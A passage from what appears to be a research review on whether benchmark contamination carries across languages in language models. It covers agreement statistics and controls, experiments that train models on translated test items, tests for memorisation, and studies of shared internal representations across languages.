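| New method, expected matches | 700 | 0 | 60 | 760 |
| New method, actual matches | 700 | 0 | 100 | 800 |

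Agreement rose from 62% to 80%, but higher accuracy accounts for 14 of those 18 points. The other four come entirely from items that the model got wrong in both languages. When each item has one correct answer and the scoring is exact, any change in agreement that accuracy doesn't explain must come from such items, because two correct answers always match and a correct answer never matches a wrong one. In such a test, the stratified comparison only compares how often the wrong answers match.

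Diskind and colleagues use two statistical tests to check whether the extra agreement could be due to chance. One, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, compares the methods within each group and then combines the results. In the example, 220 of the 450 "neither correct" items have matching answers. If the method made no difference, we would expect 73.33 of the new method's 150 items to match, but 100 do, a difference of 26.67. The test adds up these differences over the groups, squares the sum and divides the result by the variance expected from chance. Only one group contributes here, so the result is 26.67² ÷ 25, or about 28. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

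The second test, a logistic regression, estimates the size of the effect:

log-odds of agreement = β₀ + β₁ × (one correct) + β₂ × (both correct) + β₃ × (new method)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies to the pair of answers and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β₃ measures how much the new method changes the odds of agreement for pairs with the same number of correct answers. If the scoring is exact, the regression can use only the "neither correct" group, since there is nothing to estimate in the other two.

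In the experiment, the old method asked each factual question directly. The new method had the model work on the question separately in each of 13 languages and took a majority vote. Agreement rose from 49.8% to 74.1%, six points above the 68.1% expected from higher accuracy alone. The coefficient β₃ was 0.89, meaning the odds of agreement were about 2.4 times as high. When the model instead reasoned in the question's own language before answering, agreement rose only 1.7 points more than expected from accuracy.

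The six points do not show that the model's knowledge became more unified. The new method puts a question in Japanese and the same question in French through the same 13 languages before the vote, which is likely to make the final answers match more often anyway. The three groups are also quite coarse. The items that a better method still gets wrong are probably harder than the ones it fixed, and their wrong options may be more tempting. Even so, this analysis separates most of the effect of accuracy from other effects, and it can also be used to compare exposed items with new ones instead of an old method with a new one.

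### Controls when running the test

Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the English questions twice to see how much its answers varied without any translation. Researchers need such repeated runs in every language they test. Tieman and Markou run each question five times per model, which gives 25 pairs of answers for every two models, and they use all of them instead of taking each model's most common answer. If a model answers A three times and B twice in both English and German, its most common answers match, but only 13 of the 25 pairs do.

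A model's probabilities, where available, can also be used to measure agreement. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models choosing between two options, one split 49% to 51% and the other 51% to 49%. The models' first choices differ, although their probabilities are nearly identical.

For multiple-choice tests, the order of the options also needs to change, because a model that always picks the same letter can appear to agree across languages. Qi and colleagues tested a technique that adjusts a model's internal activity to make other languages resemble English. After they fitted it on factual questions and applied it to the open model Aya, the model started choosing nearly the same letter every time. Its average RankC on MMMLU rose by 26.5 points, while its accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25%, which is what guessing would achieve.

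A model that always chooses A will give matching answers in every language if the options are in the same order, even if that order was shuffled. A better design uses several orders for each item, tests every language with each of them, and records which option each letter stands for. Researchers can then compare how often answers match across languages when the order is the same and when it differs. If a model always chooses A, its answers will always match under the same order and will match about 25% of the time under different orders if the orders are random, whereas the two rates will be about the same for a model that responds to the content.

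The last control accounts for the dependence between translations of the same item, since an easy problem is usually easy in every language. MGSM has 250 problems in 11 languages, including English, which gives 55 language pairs and 13,750 comparisons. If average agreement is 80% and all the comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points. In the worst case, where all 55 comparisons for a problem give the same result, there are only 250 independent observations and the margin is about five points. The true margin lies between these two values.

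Researchers can estimate the margin of error for agreement by resampling whole problems. They draw 250 problems at random from the original 250, allowing repeats, and keep all 11 versions of each problem together. They then calculate agreement, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the range of the middle 95% of results as the margin of error. Tieman and Markou similarly resample their 38 models rather than the 703 pairs of models, because each model appears in 37 pairs.

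Diskind and colleagues do not mention such an adjustment when describing their tests. They had about 18,000 questions on roughly 2,000 subjects, or about nine versions per subject. Their comparisons therefore overlap heavily, and their p-values, all below 0.001, are probably too small. The six-point gain is large enough that it would probably remain significant after a correction, but the 1.7-point gain is less certain.

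### What a report of agreement should contain

An agreement percentage is almost impossible to interpret without the accuracy in each language, the number of items and answer options, and the number of answer pairs in which both, one or neither was correct. For agreement on errors, readers also need to know which errors the researchers counted. Studies should also report the chance baseline and its assumptions, the agreement between repeated runs in one language, and a margin of error that treats all versions of an item as one cluster. If a judge model matched the answers, the study should include the judge's instructions and its error rate in each language.

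A study that measures agreement across languages should also state when its test items became public and in which languages, because agreement statistics can't show whether the model saw the items in training. Ideally, researchers would also publish every answer to every item, as Goel and colleagues urge for tests in general. Others could then calculate the measures they prefer and compare items the model may have seen with new ones.

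## Can a memorised answer carry over into another language?

The most direct way to find out is to train a model on a test in one language and then give it the same test in another. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, a wider study of reworded test questions. They trained two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on a Chinese translation of MMLU, going through the whole set 16 times, and then tested both on the English original. The training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 45.3% to 74.3% and the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 54.8% to 80.9%.

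When the team translated the questions but left the answer options in English, the scores were even higher, at 91.1% and 93.7%. Some of the benefit therefore depended on seeing the exact wording of the answers, but much of it remained when the options were also in Chinese.

### Seven languages and three tests

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training models on translated test questions. They used two open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, which are small by today's standards, and three English multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science questions chosen to require reasoning) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). They used LLaMA3-8B to translate each test into seven languages, then trained a separate version of each model for each combination of test and language. The training used next-word prediction,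 as in ordinary pretraining, but went through the test 36 times.

The table shows the percentage of questions that each version answered correctly in English.

| Language of the leaked test | LLaMA, MMLU | LLaMA, ARC | LLaMA, MathQA | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, ARC | Qwen, MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 | 60.1 | 64.2 | 39.0 |
| English | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
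| French | 79.2 | 74.9 | 95.1 | 76.1 | 69.4 | 90.4 |
| German | 65.3 | 61.2 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 61.2 | 89.2 |
| Italian | 79.9 | 79.9 | 93.1 | 75.0 | 61.8 | 88.1 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 | 77.5 | 63.7 | 89.5 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 56.2 | 86.6 | 67.9 | 84.0 | 79.8 |
| Japanese | 66.2 | 66.3 | 84.1 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 | 62.0 | 52.6 | 77.2 |

On MMLU and MathQA, leaking translated test questions to the model raised its English score in every language tested, but the size of the gain varied a lot. Exposure to the Spanish questions raised LLaMA's MMLU score from 63.8% to 80.6%, about half the gain from exposure to the English questions. On MathQA, exposure to the French questions raised its score from 42.0% to 95.1%, which was 95% of the gain from the English questions.

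Numbers probably explain the difference between the two tests. The quantities in MathQA's questions and most of its answer options are numerals, which look the same in French and English. A model that has memorised a French problem can recognise the English version by its numbers and pick the stored answer without translating anything. MGSM has the same weakness.

Results on ARC Challenge were mixed, with scores falling in seven of the 14 cases, most sharply for LLaMA after Korean exposure, from 60.8% to 46.2%. Yao and colleagues suspect poor translations and suggest that reasoning in words is harder to memorise than facts or arithmetic. The second explanation doesn't fit well with the English row, where both models memorised over 90% of ARC's answers. The difficulty must have been in using the Korean version to answer the English one. Intensive training on a small set of Korean text can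 also damage a model's general abilities. The score reflects the benefit of the leak minus that damage, so a fall doesn't prove that nothing carried over.

European languages usually raised English scores more than Asian ones did. On MMLU, LLaMA averaged 76% after European exposure and 68% after Asian exposure, and Qwen averaged 75% and 64%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the European languages share more word fragments with English, or that models represent their concepts more similarly. The gap may also exist because LLaMA translated into French better than into Korean. Two large exceptions were German, which gave LLaMA the smallest MMLU gain of all seven languages, and Chinese, which gave Qwen, a Chinese model, by far its largest gain on ARC.

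The experiment had no held-out questions, so it cannot show how much of each gain came from memory. Practice on thousands of test questions might also teach a model something general. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, offers some evidence for this. The models' developers deliberately mixed test items into the last phase of training, then evaluated the model on four tests they had not included. When test items made up 16% of the mix, the score on CareQA, a set of medical questions, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%. Scores on the other three tests changed by less than two points. A general improvement as large as the 17-point gain on CareQA could account for many of the MMLU gains in the table, but hardly for the rise from 42% to 95% on MathQA.

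### Replacing the wrong options

Yao and colleagues designed a second test, "choice confusion", to distinguish memory from real improvement. They replaced the wrong options of each question with correct answers to other questions and shuffled the order. One MMLU question asks what the soul is harmed by lacking, according to Socrates. The original options are knowledge, wealth, community and courage. In the new version, the correct answer, knowledge, appears alongside China, a wireless access point and a chemical formula. This should be much easier for anyone who understands the question, but a model that has memorised each option as the correct answer to some question may choose wrongly.

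The clean LLaMA model improved from 63.8% to 90.1% on the easier version of MMLU. The LLaMA model trained on Spanish fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, and the one trained on French fell from 79.2% to 36.5%. The next table gives the change in percentage points for all the models trained on translations.

| Model and test | Change, clean model | Change, models trained on translations |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, MMLU | +26.3 | −42.7 to −9.1 |
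| LLaMA, ARC | +12.7 | −53.5 to +13.8 |
| LLaMA, MathQA | +13.6 | +1.0 to +5.9 |
| Qwen, MMLU | +17.5 | −7.5 to +4.4 |
| Qwen, ARC | +21.8 | −49.5 to −26.1 |
| Qwen, MathQA | +5.7 | −0.9 to +4.6 |

In 41 of 42 cases, the exposed model gained less than the clean one. The exception is LLaMA on ARC after German exposure, which gained 13.8 points. That exposure had raised its original ARC score by only 0.3 points, so there was little inflation to detect.

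A low result is harder to interpret than this record suggests. Qwen's ARC score fell slightly after German exposure, from 64.2% to 61.2%, so the leak had not inflated it. But the model scored only 29.2% on the easier version, so it would count as contaminated under choice confusion. That label would be correct, but it could wrongly imply that the leak had inflated the model's score on the original version.

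The procedure also changes both the options and their order. If a model had memorised the letter of each correct answer, shuffling alone would be enough to reduce it to guessing. The exposed Qwen models scored between 25% and 35% on the altered ARC, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A version of the test that only shuffled the original options would have separated the effect of the new order from the effect of the new options.

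On MathQA, LLaMA trained on French problems got 96.1% on the altered test, because the right number was still among the options and the model could still link it to the question. A model that has memorised enough can therefore pass the choice confusion test without reasoning. It fails only if it has memorised which answers were correct but not which question each belongs to, or if it depends on the position of the answer. On MathQA, the test identifies exposed models mainly because their scores had almost no room to improve, and Qwen's Japanese version gained only one point less than the clean model.

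Yao and colleagues applied choice confusion to 12 publicly available models and flagged three as possibly contaminated. One was Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, whose MMLU score changed only from 23.8% to 25.0%. Both scores are about what a model would get by guessing, so Phi-2 was probably failing to answer in the required format, and a leak is unlikely to have helped it.

### From English into other languages

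In these experiments, the leak was in another language and the test was in English. In practice, the leak is probably more often in English and the test in another language, since most popular tests began in English and their questions have been online longest in that language.

Yao and colleagues also tested their LLaMA models on MMLU in several languages. The version trained on French had the highest average. The version trained on English scored 98% in English but averaged only 51.97%, the second-lowest result, so most of what it had memorised did not help it in the other languages. Determining whether English exposure helped at all outside English requires comparing the model's score in each language with the clean model's score in that language, because a clean LLaMA is also weaker in Korean than in English.

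Yao and colleagues propose that a model has one store of knowledge and that each language is an interface to it, some better than others. This would explain why the effect of the same questions depended on the training language. It does not obviously explain why English, the language LLaMA handles best, did so badly as a source language. The 36 rounds of English-only training may have made the model worse at the other languages, which would lower the average even if some answers carried over.

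In *OWL*, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for the same direction of transfer in models they had not trained. They collected about 31,500 passages from 20 books in ten languages. They made new translations for six of the languages, including Yoruba, Malagasy and Tahitian, so the models could not have read those versions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, named the book and its author for 69% of the newly translated passages. But when the team removed a character's name from a passage, the model filled in the right name only 6% of the time.

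So a model can recognise a text it knows from English in a language where it has never seen that text, even if nobody deliberately trained it on the text repeatedly. The link between the gist of a passage and its title carries over much better than the details do. A memorised answer to a test question could carry over like a title or like the details. It resembles a title because one short answer belongs to the whole text of the question. But a great many other documents discuss famous novels, and a well-known character's name in a passage makes the novel much easier to identify. Very few test questions are discussed that widely.

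*Gaperon* also reports that its largest model's average score in French rose from 63.8% to 78.7% after training on test items. This gain can count as evidence of transfer from English only if the leaked material contained no French versions of the tests.

### Memorised translations

Memorised answers are easy to recognise in translation tests because each one is a whole sentence. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two models on FLORES-200, a set of sentences that professional translators have put into some 200 languages. The models were Bloomz, whose developers disclosed that they had trained it on FLORES, and Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers reported no such training. Each model translated 997 sentences between all pairs of 15 languages.

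Bloomz produced near-copies of the published FLORES translations. Its BLEU score from English into Tamil was 87.6, whereas two good translators working separately would rarely score more than half that against each other. On two other collections of English-Tamil sentences, Bloomz scored 0.1 and 0.8. Its scores fell in the same way for Malayalam and Odia. Bloomz could hardly translate into these languages, and its FLORES results came from memorisation.

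The language of the source sentence made surprisingly little difference. Bloomz had no training in Ewe or Māori, but when given a FLORES sentence in either language, it still scored above 10 in a few target languages, higher than the clean Llama. Once Bloomz had memorised a Tamil sentence, it could produce that sentence in response to many different inputs. Tan and colleagues call this target-side memorisation.

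Bloomz's developers did not specify which language pairs they had used, so the team ran a controlled version of the experiment. They trained Llama on FLORES in 11 languages, always translating into or out of English, in three passes over the data. They then tested pairs absent from training, such as German to Tamil. BLEU rose for most of the new pairs, by up to 16 points, although it mostly fell for translations into Vietnamese and Swahili. COMET, which measures whether a translation has the right meaning, fell for nearly every pair. The team suspects that the model recited some sentences word for word and translated the rest worse than before, which would explain why BLEU mostly rose while COMET fell.

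This is strong evidence that a question in one language can retrieve an answer stored in association with another. However, the model had already seen the German and Tamil sentences, each paired with English, and only the connection between them was new. The result therefore doesn't quite show that a model can learn something in English and produce it in German.

Tan and colleagues tested what triggers the memory by replacing names and numbers in the input. Replacing one in a sentence lowered Bloomz's score by 5 to 10 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 10 to 20. They conclude that names help the model recall the memorised text. However, they scored the output against the original translation, which still contained the old names, so even a perfect translation of the new sentence would lose points. For this reason, the clean Llama lost about 5 points with one replacement and about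 10 with all of them. Only Bloomz's loss beyond that can be due to memory, and for some language pairs there was little or none. Bloomz still produced the memorised output for many heavily altered sentences, which suggests that changing Janet's name in the duck problem would not be enough to stop a model from recalling the answer.

### Does deliberate training exaggerate the effect?

The main objection to applying the experiments above to real models is that commercial models aren't trained on MMLU alone, 36 times in a row. In ordinary pretraining, a leaked question appears a few times among billions of other documents, and the model may forget it.

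Leaked test items raise scores less when they are mixed with ordinary text. In *Gaperon*, the developers mixed them this way, and the model never approached perfect scores. Test items had to make up 16% of the final training phase for an 8-billion-parameter model to match Qwen2-7B, a good open model of 2024. At the highest proportions, the model was trained on the test items several hundred times.

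*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted test questions with their answers into pretraining data, between 4 and 144 times each, and kept 10,000 questions out for comparison. The model's advantage on the leaked questions grew with the number of repetitions and shrank as training continued, as *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) also found. Questions repeated 144 times still had a significant advantage after the model had trained on five times the amount of data considered optimal for its size. Neither experiment is known to have translated the questions, so they show how long the advantage lasts within one language but not whether it carries over into another.

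Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, come closest to combining realistic pretraining with several languages. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and inserted sentences from a 2023 translation competition 1, 10 or 100 times. When a sentence appeared together with its translation, scores rose by up to 30 BLEU points in the larger model and about 9 in the smaller one. Even a single copy had an effect. Much of the effect faded if the leak came early. In one case, a jump of about 70 points shrank to about 40 after another 100,000 training steps. The objection is only partly right, because a leak at the very end of training does have a larger final effect than an early one, but the largest came from leaks spread evenly through training, which is how they would normally occur.

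When the training data contained only the original sentences, or only the translations, scores rose slightly and inconsistently. The gains were about the same on the competition's 2024 sentences, which the models had not seen, so memorisation explains hardly any of them. This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues, who attribute Bloomz's results to memorised target text.

The two findings are compatible if the form of the exposure matters. Bloomz and the retrained Llama were trained to produce each memorised sentence when asked for a translation, while the models of Kocyigit and colleagues were trained on it only as standalone text. A leaked test question is more like the Bloomz and Llama case because it normally comes with its answer, so the model can store the link between them in English and then only has to recognise the question in German. It also has to recall just a number or a letter,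 whereas a translation test requires a full sentence.

Another of their results suggests that models can connect a sentence with its translation even when the two never appear side by side in training. When the team inserted them as separate documents in different parts of the training data, scores rose more than when they inserted the translation alone, especially in the larger model. Leaks had no measurable effect in Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese, which were almost absent from the training data, so a leak apparently helps only if the model can already process that language reasonably well.

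None of these experiments tested a model in another language on an English question that had been leaked, with its answer, a few times during pretraining. This case matters most for tests such as MGSM, and the size of the effect is unknown. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) varies the amount of Arabic exposure, but it does this by further training finished models, and its results are more relevant to how leaks affect agreement.

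Some evidence also comes from models tested as their developers released them. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *CULTIVAR*, rewrote 200 FLORES sentences for each of 27 combinations of language and place, replacing people, organisations and locations with local ones but keeping the structure. They rewrote the English reference translations to match, which avoids the scoring problem in the earlier study of names. Then they had 32 open models translate both sets into English. Most models' scores changed by less than two BLEU points, with an average fall of half a point, so few can have relied heavily on remembering the original names and facts. Two models lost more than eight points. Memory of FLORES could plausibly explain this, but so could trouble with unfamiliar local names. Models built for translation also tended to do worse on the rewritten sentences.

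## Do models solve each translation separately?

A model that answers 18 to the duck problem in English, German and Spanish may have memorised the answer separately in each language, memorised it once and recalled it in all three, or worked it out by the same method each time.

*Separate learning* means that the model learned the answer separately from English, German and Spanish text and holds three unconnected copies. With *shared storage*, it learned the answer once and retrieves the same copy whatever the language. With *shared computation*, it converts each version of the question into a common internal form, often one close to English, and works out the answer from that. The table shows what each explanation predicts if researchers change the model or the question.

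| | Researchers alter the stored answer in English | Researchers change the numbers in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | Only the English answer changes | The model still gives the old answer |
| Shared storage | The answer changes in every language | The model still gives the old answer |
| Shared computation | There is no stored answer to alter | The answer changes in every language |

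A model is more likely to make the same mistake in several languages if those languages share a stored answer or a calculation than if it learned each answer separately. Real models can combine all three arrangements. For example, a model might store one copy of a fact for both English and French, and another for Arabic.

### Do languages share stored facts?

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tested this by altering facts inside a model. Suppose a model gives London as Alan Turing's birthplace in both English and French. The researchers adjust a small part of the network so that the model names a different city in English, then ask the same question in French. If the model gives the new city, the two languages share the stored fact. If it still answers London, they probably store the fact separately, even though their answers matched before the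 edit.

The team collected about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, and edited 500 facts that each model knew in each language. All were open models from 2022 and 2023 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the highest averages any model reached.

| | Facts known in one language that the model also knew in another | Edits that carried over to the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Languages with different scripts (BLOOM) | 36% | 8.4% |
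| Languages with the same script (Mistral) | 54.7% | 37.6% |

In both rows, the model knew the same fact in two languages more often than an edit made in one carried over to the other. Edits spread more easily among Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, which are written in Cyrillic, than between them and languages in Latin script. Knowledge showed the opposite pattern, overlapping more between the two scripts than among the Cyrillic languages.

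This pattern could arise because some facts are repeated much more often than others. If a model could recall a fact in a Cyrillic-script language, it had a 40% to 60% chance of recalling it in a Latin-script one, but only a 10% to 20% chance in the other direction. A weak model that can recall a fact in Bulgarian can probably do so because the fact is common in text, including English text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports this explanation. Within each language, the model it studied was more likely to recall facts that occurred more often in the training data, and it recalled Russian facts almost perfectly once they had appeared more than 1,000 times. A model can learn such facts separately in a dozen languages and give the same answer in all of them.

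An edit that fails to spread is weaker evidence than one that does. "Turing" is spelled the same in English and French but differently in Arabic, so the edit may have attached to the spelling of the name even though the fact itself could be shared. The model also has to write the new city correctly in the other script, which is hard for a model that knew only 12% of the facts in an average language. Three editing methods gave similar results, but Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that these mostly changed the middle of the network and may have missed connections elsewhere.

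### Facts from a single language

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for shared storage without examining the model's internals, so their test also works on commercial systems. They asked about facts that a model had probably been trained on in only one language. For instance, Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. Meister has an article in the German Wikipedia but not in the other 11 editions they checked. If a model can name Meister when asked in Korean, it has probably carried the fact over from German.

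The test has 384 questions, each in 12 languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model from early 2025, answered correctly in both the language of the question and the source language for 41.6% of all the versions. The *transfer score* measures how often a model that could give a fact in the source language could also give it in the language of the question. Gemini scored 65.0%, GPT-4o 67.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.8%. Four small open models scored between 17% and 40%.

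These models must therefore share many facts between languages, but about a third of the best models' knowledge did not carry over. Script mattered, as it did in the editing experiments. Gemini's transfer score was 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian, though the German figure rests on only 16 questions. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet. Many of the answers are probably names, which a model can copy unchanged between languages with the same alphabet.

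Goldman and colleagues then gave the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints.

| What the model received with the question | Correct in both languages |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% |
| Advice to use its knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| The name of the source language | 41.4% |
| The title of the Wikipedia article, in that language | 47.4% |
| The relevant passage, in that language | 94.3% |

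The model could easily translate an answer when given the passage. Its main problem was recalling the fact when the question was in another language. The hints also helped it recall some facts that it had seemed not to have stored.

The test assumes that a missing Wikipedia article means little or no training text on the subject in that language. That won't always be true, since a Korean film site could mention Meister. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be the model learning the same fact separately in each language, but Goldman and colleagues argue that this risk is much greater in ordinary translated tests, which contain many famous facts that a model could have memorised in each language.

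Newer models have the same difficulty. Diskind and colleagues tested models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, and found that routing a question through another language recovered facts that the models missed when asked directly. On *ECLeKTic*, answering through English raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, and letting the model choose a language after considering where the fact came from raised it by 15. Reasoning in the question's own language raised it by only 6, so extra thinking time does not explain most of the 15-point gain. If every language had equal access to one shared store of facts, the choice of language would make little difference.

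### Measurements inside the network

A model can calculate Janet's income without having memorised it, unlike the name of the actor who dubs Brad Pitt in German. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* examines how three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model reached answers to maths problems in 11 languages. The problems came from MGSM and from translated versions of the AIME, a much harder American competition.

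The team let the models write out their reasoning, then cut it off at various points and made them answer. With no written reasoning, the models got around 20% of MGSM right on a single attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese. When the team averaged accuracy over all the cut-off points, the largest model scored 0.75 in English, 0.67 in German and 0.38 in Swahili. On the AIME it scored only 0.18 in English. The team attributes this difference to the models working out easy answers internally before writing them down. But MGSM has also been public for longer than these AIME problems, and a memorised answer needs no written steps either, so the team checked for memorisation separately by editing the questions.

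To see how the answers formed, the researchers used the *logit lens*. A language model passes text through dozens of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's hidden state into a prediction of the next word or digit. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows what the model would produce if it stopped there. In the duck problem, 18 might rank thousandth among the candidates in an early layer and first in the last one.

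Within each model, the correct answer rose through the rankings in much the same way in all 11 languages, and the team concluded that the mechanism is largely the same in each. This is reasonable evidence against a completely separate solver for every language. However, the measure itself makes the languages look somewhat alike, because the answers are the same numerals in every version and the team tracked only the first token of each answer, which for 18 may be just the 1. The rise also doesn't show that the model calculated the answer, since a recalled 18 would have to climb the rankings too. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) applies the logit lens to factual recall across languages, which requires no calculation.

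The second measurement compared the hidden states directly. If *a* is the hidden state for the German version of a problem and *b* the one for the English version, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The team used it to compare the hidden state at the end of the reasoning written so far with the state at the same point in English, in every layer and at every cut-off point.

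German, Chinese, Russian and other languages with a lot of training text were consistently closer to English than Japanese or Telugu were. The team then separated the problems that a model solved at least once in ten attempts from those it never solved.

| Language | Similarity to English |
|---|---|
| German | High, and nearly as high for unsolved problems as for solved ones |
| Thai | Higher for solved problems than for unsolved ones |
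| Swahili | Lower for both, with relatively more similarity to other languages |

German problems resembled English ones almost as closely when the model failed to solve them as when it succeeded, so shared correct answers alone cannot explain the similarity. The team concluded that the model processes German much as it processes English, whether or not it solves the problem. It seems to process Swahili more separately from English.

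The German result also shows that this measure is a poor guide to whether the model answers correctly. A model that fails a problem in German may well solve it in English, yet the two hidden states remain close. The similarity must therefore depend heavily on what the text is about, and much less on whether the model will reach the right answer. The comparisons only paired versions of the same problem, so they don't show how much of the similarity any two pieces of mathematical working would share. The team adds that related languages may look similar for purely linguistic reasons, although this would not explain the high figures for Chinese.

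### Models that think in English

In many current models, the shared path is visible without special tools. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often in English even when the question is in another language.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, recorded the language of this working for six open models. On AIME problems translated into 11 languages, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned in English 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the question's language. The Chinese model GLM-4.7 was in the same range for most languages. The results were similar on INCLUDE, the collection of regional examination questions, even though the models usually gave their final answers in the question's language.

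MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, was an exception, reasoning in the question's language between 33% and 100% of the time. Qwen3-235B was another on INCLUDE, where it always reasoned in the question's language, but it mostly used English for the AIME problems. The language of reasoning can therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

The researchers also sorted Qwen3-235B's mistakes on the AIME problems by hand. In French, Russian and Thai, every mistake came from faulty logic or arithmetic rather than from misunderstanding the question. They conclude that such tests mainly measure mathematical ability that the model exercises in English, rather than how well it handles other languages.

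Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, found a practical reason for the habit. When they made models reason in the language of the question, accuracy generally fell. It fell more in languages with less training text, and more on expert-level science questions than on MGSM.

But reasoning in English adds a translation step, which can fail. Saji and colleagues had another model judge which of QwQ-32B's wrong answers on MGSM came from mistranslating the question. The share was 30% in languages with plenty of training text and 77% in those with little. This seems to conflict with the finding that misunderstandings are rare, but the difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the discrepancy. A strong model makes few arithmetic mistakes on school problems, so misreadings make up a larger share of its errors. An automatic judge may also count some of the translation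 errors in MGSM itself as the model's.

Working in English can also undo a translation that was meant to hide a test item from a model that had memorised it. A model that receives the duck problem in Swahili may begin by restating it in English, and a good restatement will closely resemble the text that has been on the web since 2021. If the model memorised the English version, this near-original wording could trigger its memory.

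### Why translations are not independent trials

A model that sends every language through the same English working is more like 11 interpreters passing on one person's answer than 11 people solving the problem separately. Agreement among the interpreters mostly shows that they are competent, while 11 people separately getting 18 would be strong evidence that 18 is right.

An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model understands a question 95% of the time in both German and Spanish. When it does, it gives the same answer as it would in English, which is right for 80% of the items. Assume also that misread questions always lead to wrong answers that never match. The model's accuracy in German and in Spanish is then 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%.

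| | Agreement between German and Spanish |
|---|---|
| The model solves each version independently | 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% |
| Both versions feed into the same English answer | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% |

The 90% depends only on how well the model reads the two languages. It would still be 90% if half the English answers were wrong, or if the model had memorised them all. Agreement far above the chance baseline is therefore good evidence that something connects the languages, but that could be a shared calculation or a shared memory.

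A mistake in translating from Swahili will usually affect only the Swahili answer and lower agreement. A mistake in the English working, such as forgetting the muffins, can affect every language and raise agreement on wrong answers. Adding a twelfth language to the test would show whether the model can read that language, but would add very little evidence about how the model gets from the question to the answer.

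### Recall and calculation on the same path

Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, looked for the parts of a network that do the calculating in three small open models, using GSM8K problems in English, German, French and Hindi. They scored each parameter by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals reaching it, and kept those that scored highly on maths problems but not on general language tests. They then measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of parameters kept for both by the number kept for at least one.

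The sets partly overlapped, most in the middle layers. Switching these parameters off generally harmed maths much more than other abilities, and slightly strengthening them mainly corrected arithmetic slips. This suggests that the languages share some machinery for calculating. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) cites earlier supporting work in which a single circuit handled both digits and Spanish number words.

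But the overlap was far from complete, and it was smaller between English and Hindi than between German and Hindi. This difference may result from how overlap was measured, because English had the largest set of maths parameters, which increases the denominator. Shomali and colleagues also suggest that languages other than English might share some mechanisms of their own.

Models can also use a shared route to recall facts. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) traces this recall in different languages and finds that models pass through a set of concepts centred on English before answering in the language of the question. When the researchers intervened at particular stages, recall changed as they had predicted. This route is much like the English-centred one reported for maths problems.

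Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared recall and reasoning directly in four families of open models. They averaged the hidden states for questions that call for reasoning, did the same for questions that call for memory, and subtracted one average from the other:

reasoning direction = average state for reasoning questions − average state for memory questions

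The resulting direction separated the two groups regardless of language. MGSM problems fell on the same side as English maths problems, and Chinese humanities questions fell on the same side as English factual ones. Programming tasks, which need both abilities, lay near the boundary. Moving the hidden states along this direction also improved the models' answers, so the direction affects how the models answer as well as marking the type of question.

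This direction may not distinguish a model that reasoned its way to 18 from one that remembered it, because Hong and colleagues grouped the questions by what they ask for. They counted all of GSM8K and MGSM as reasoning, including any problems whose answers the models had memorised. They also measured the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer, when a leaked maths problem still looks like a maths problem. To find out whether the direction can detect recall, researchers would need to compare maths problems that a model has memorised with similar ones it has never seen.

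Evidence so far indicates that models often don't solve each translation separately, especially in languages with plenty of training text. If a model converts the German duck problem into something close to English, it may then subtract the seven eggs and multiply by two, or it may recall the answer, 18, that it memorised with the English text. In either case, it can convert the answer back into German in the same way.

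## Does contamination raise agreement across languages?

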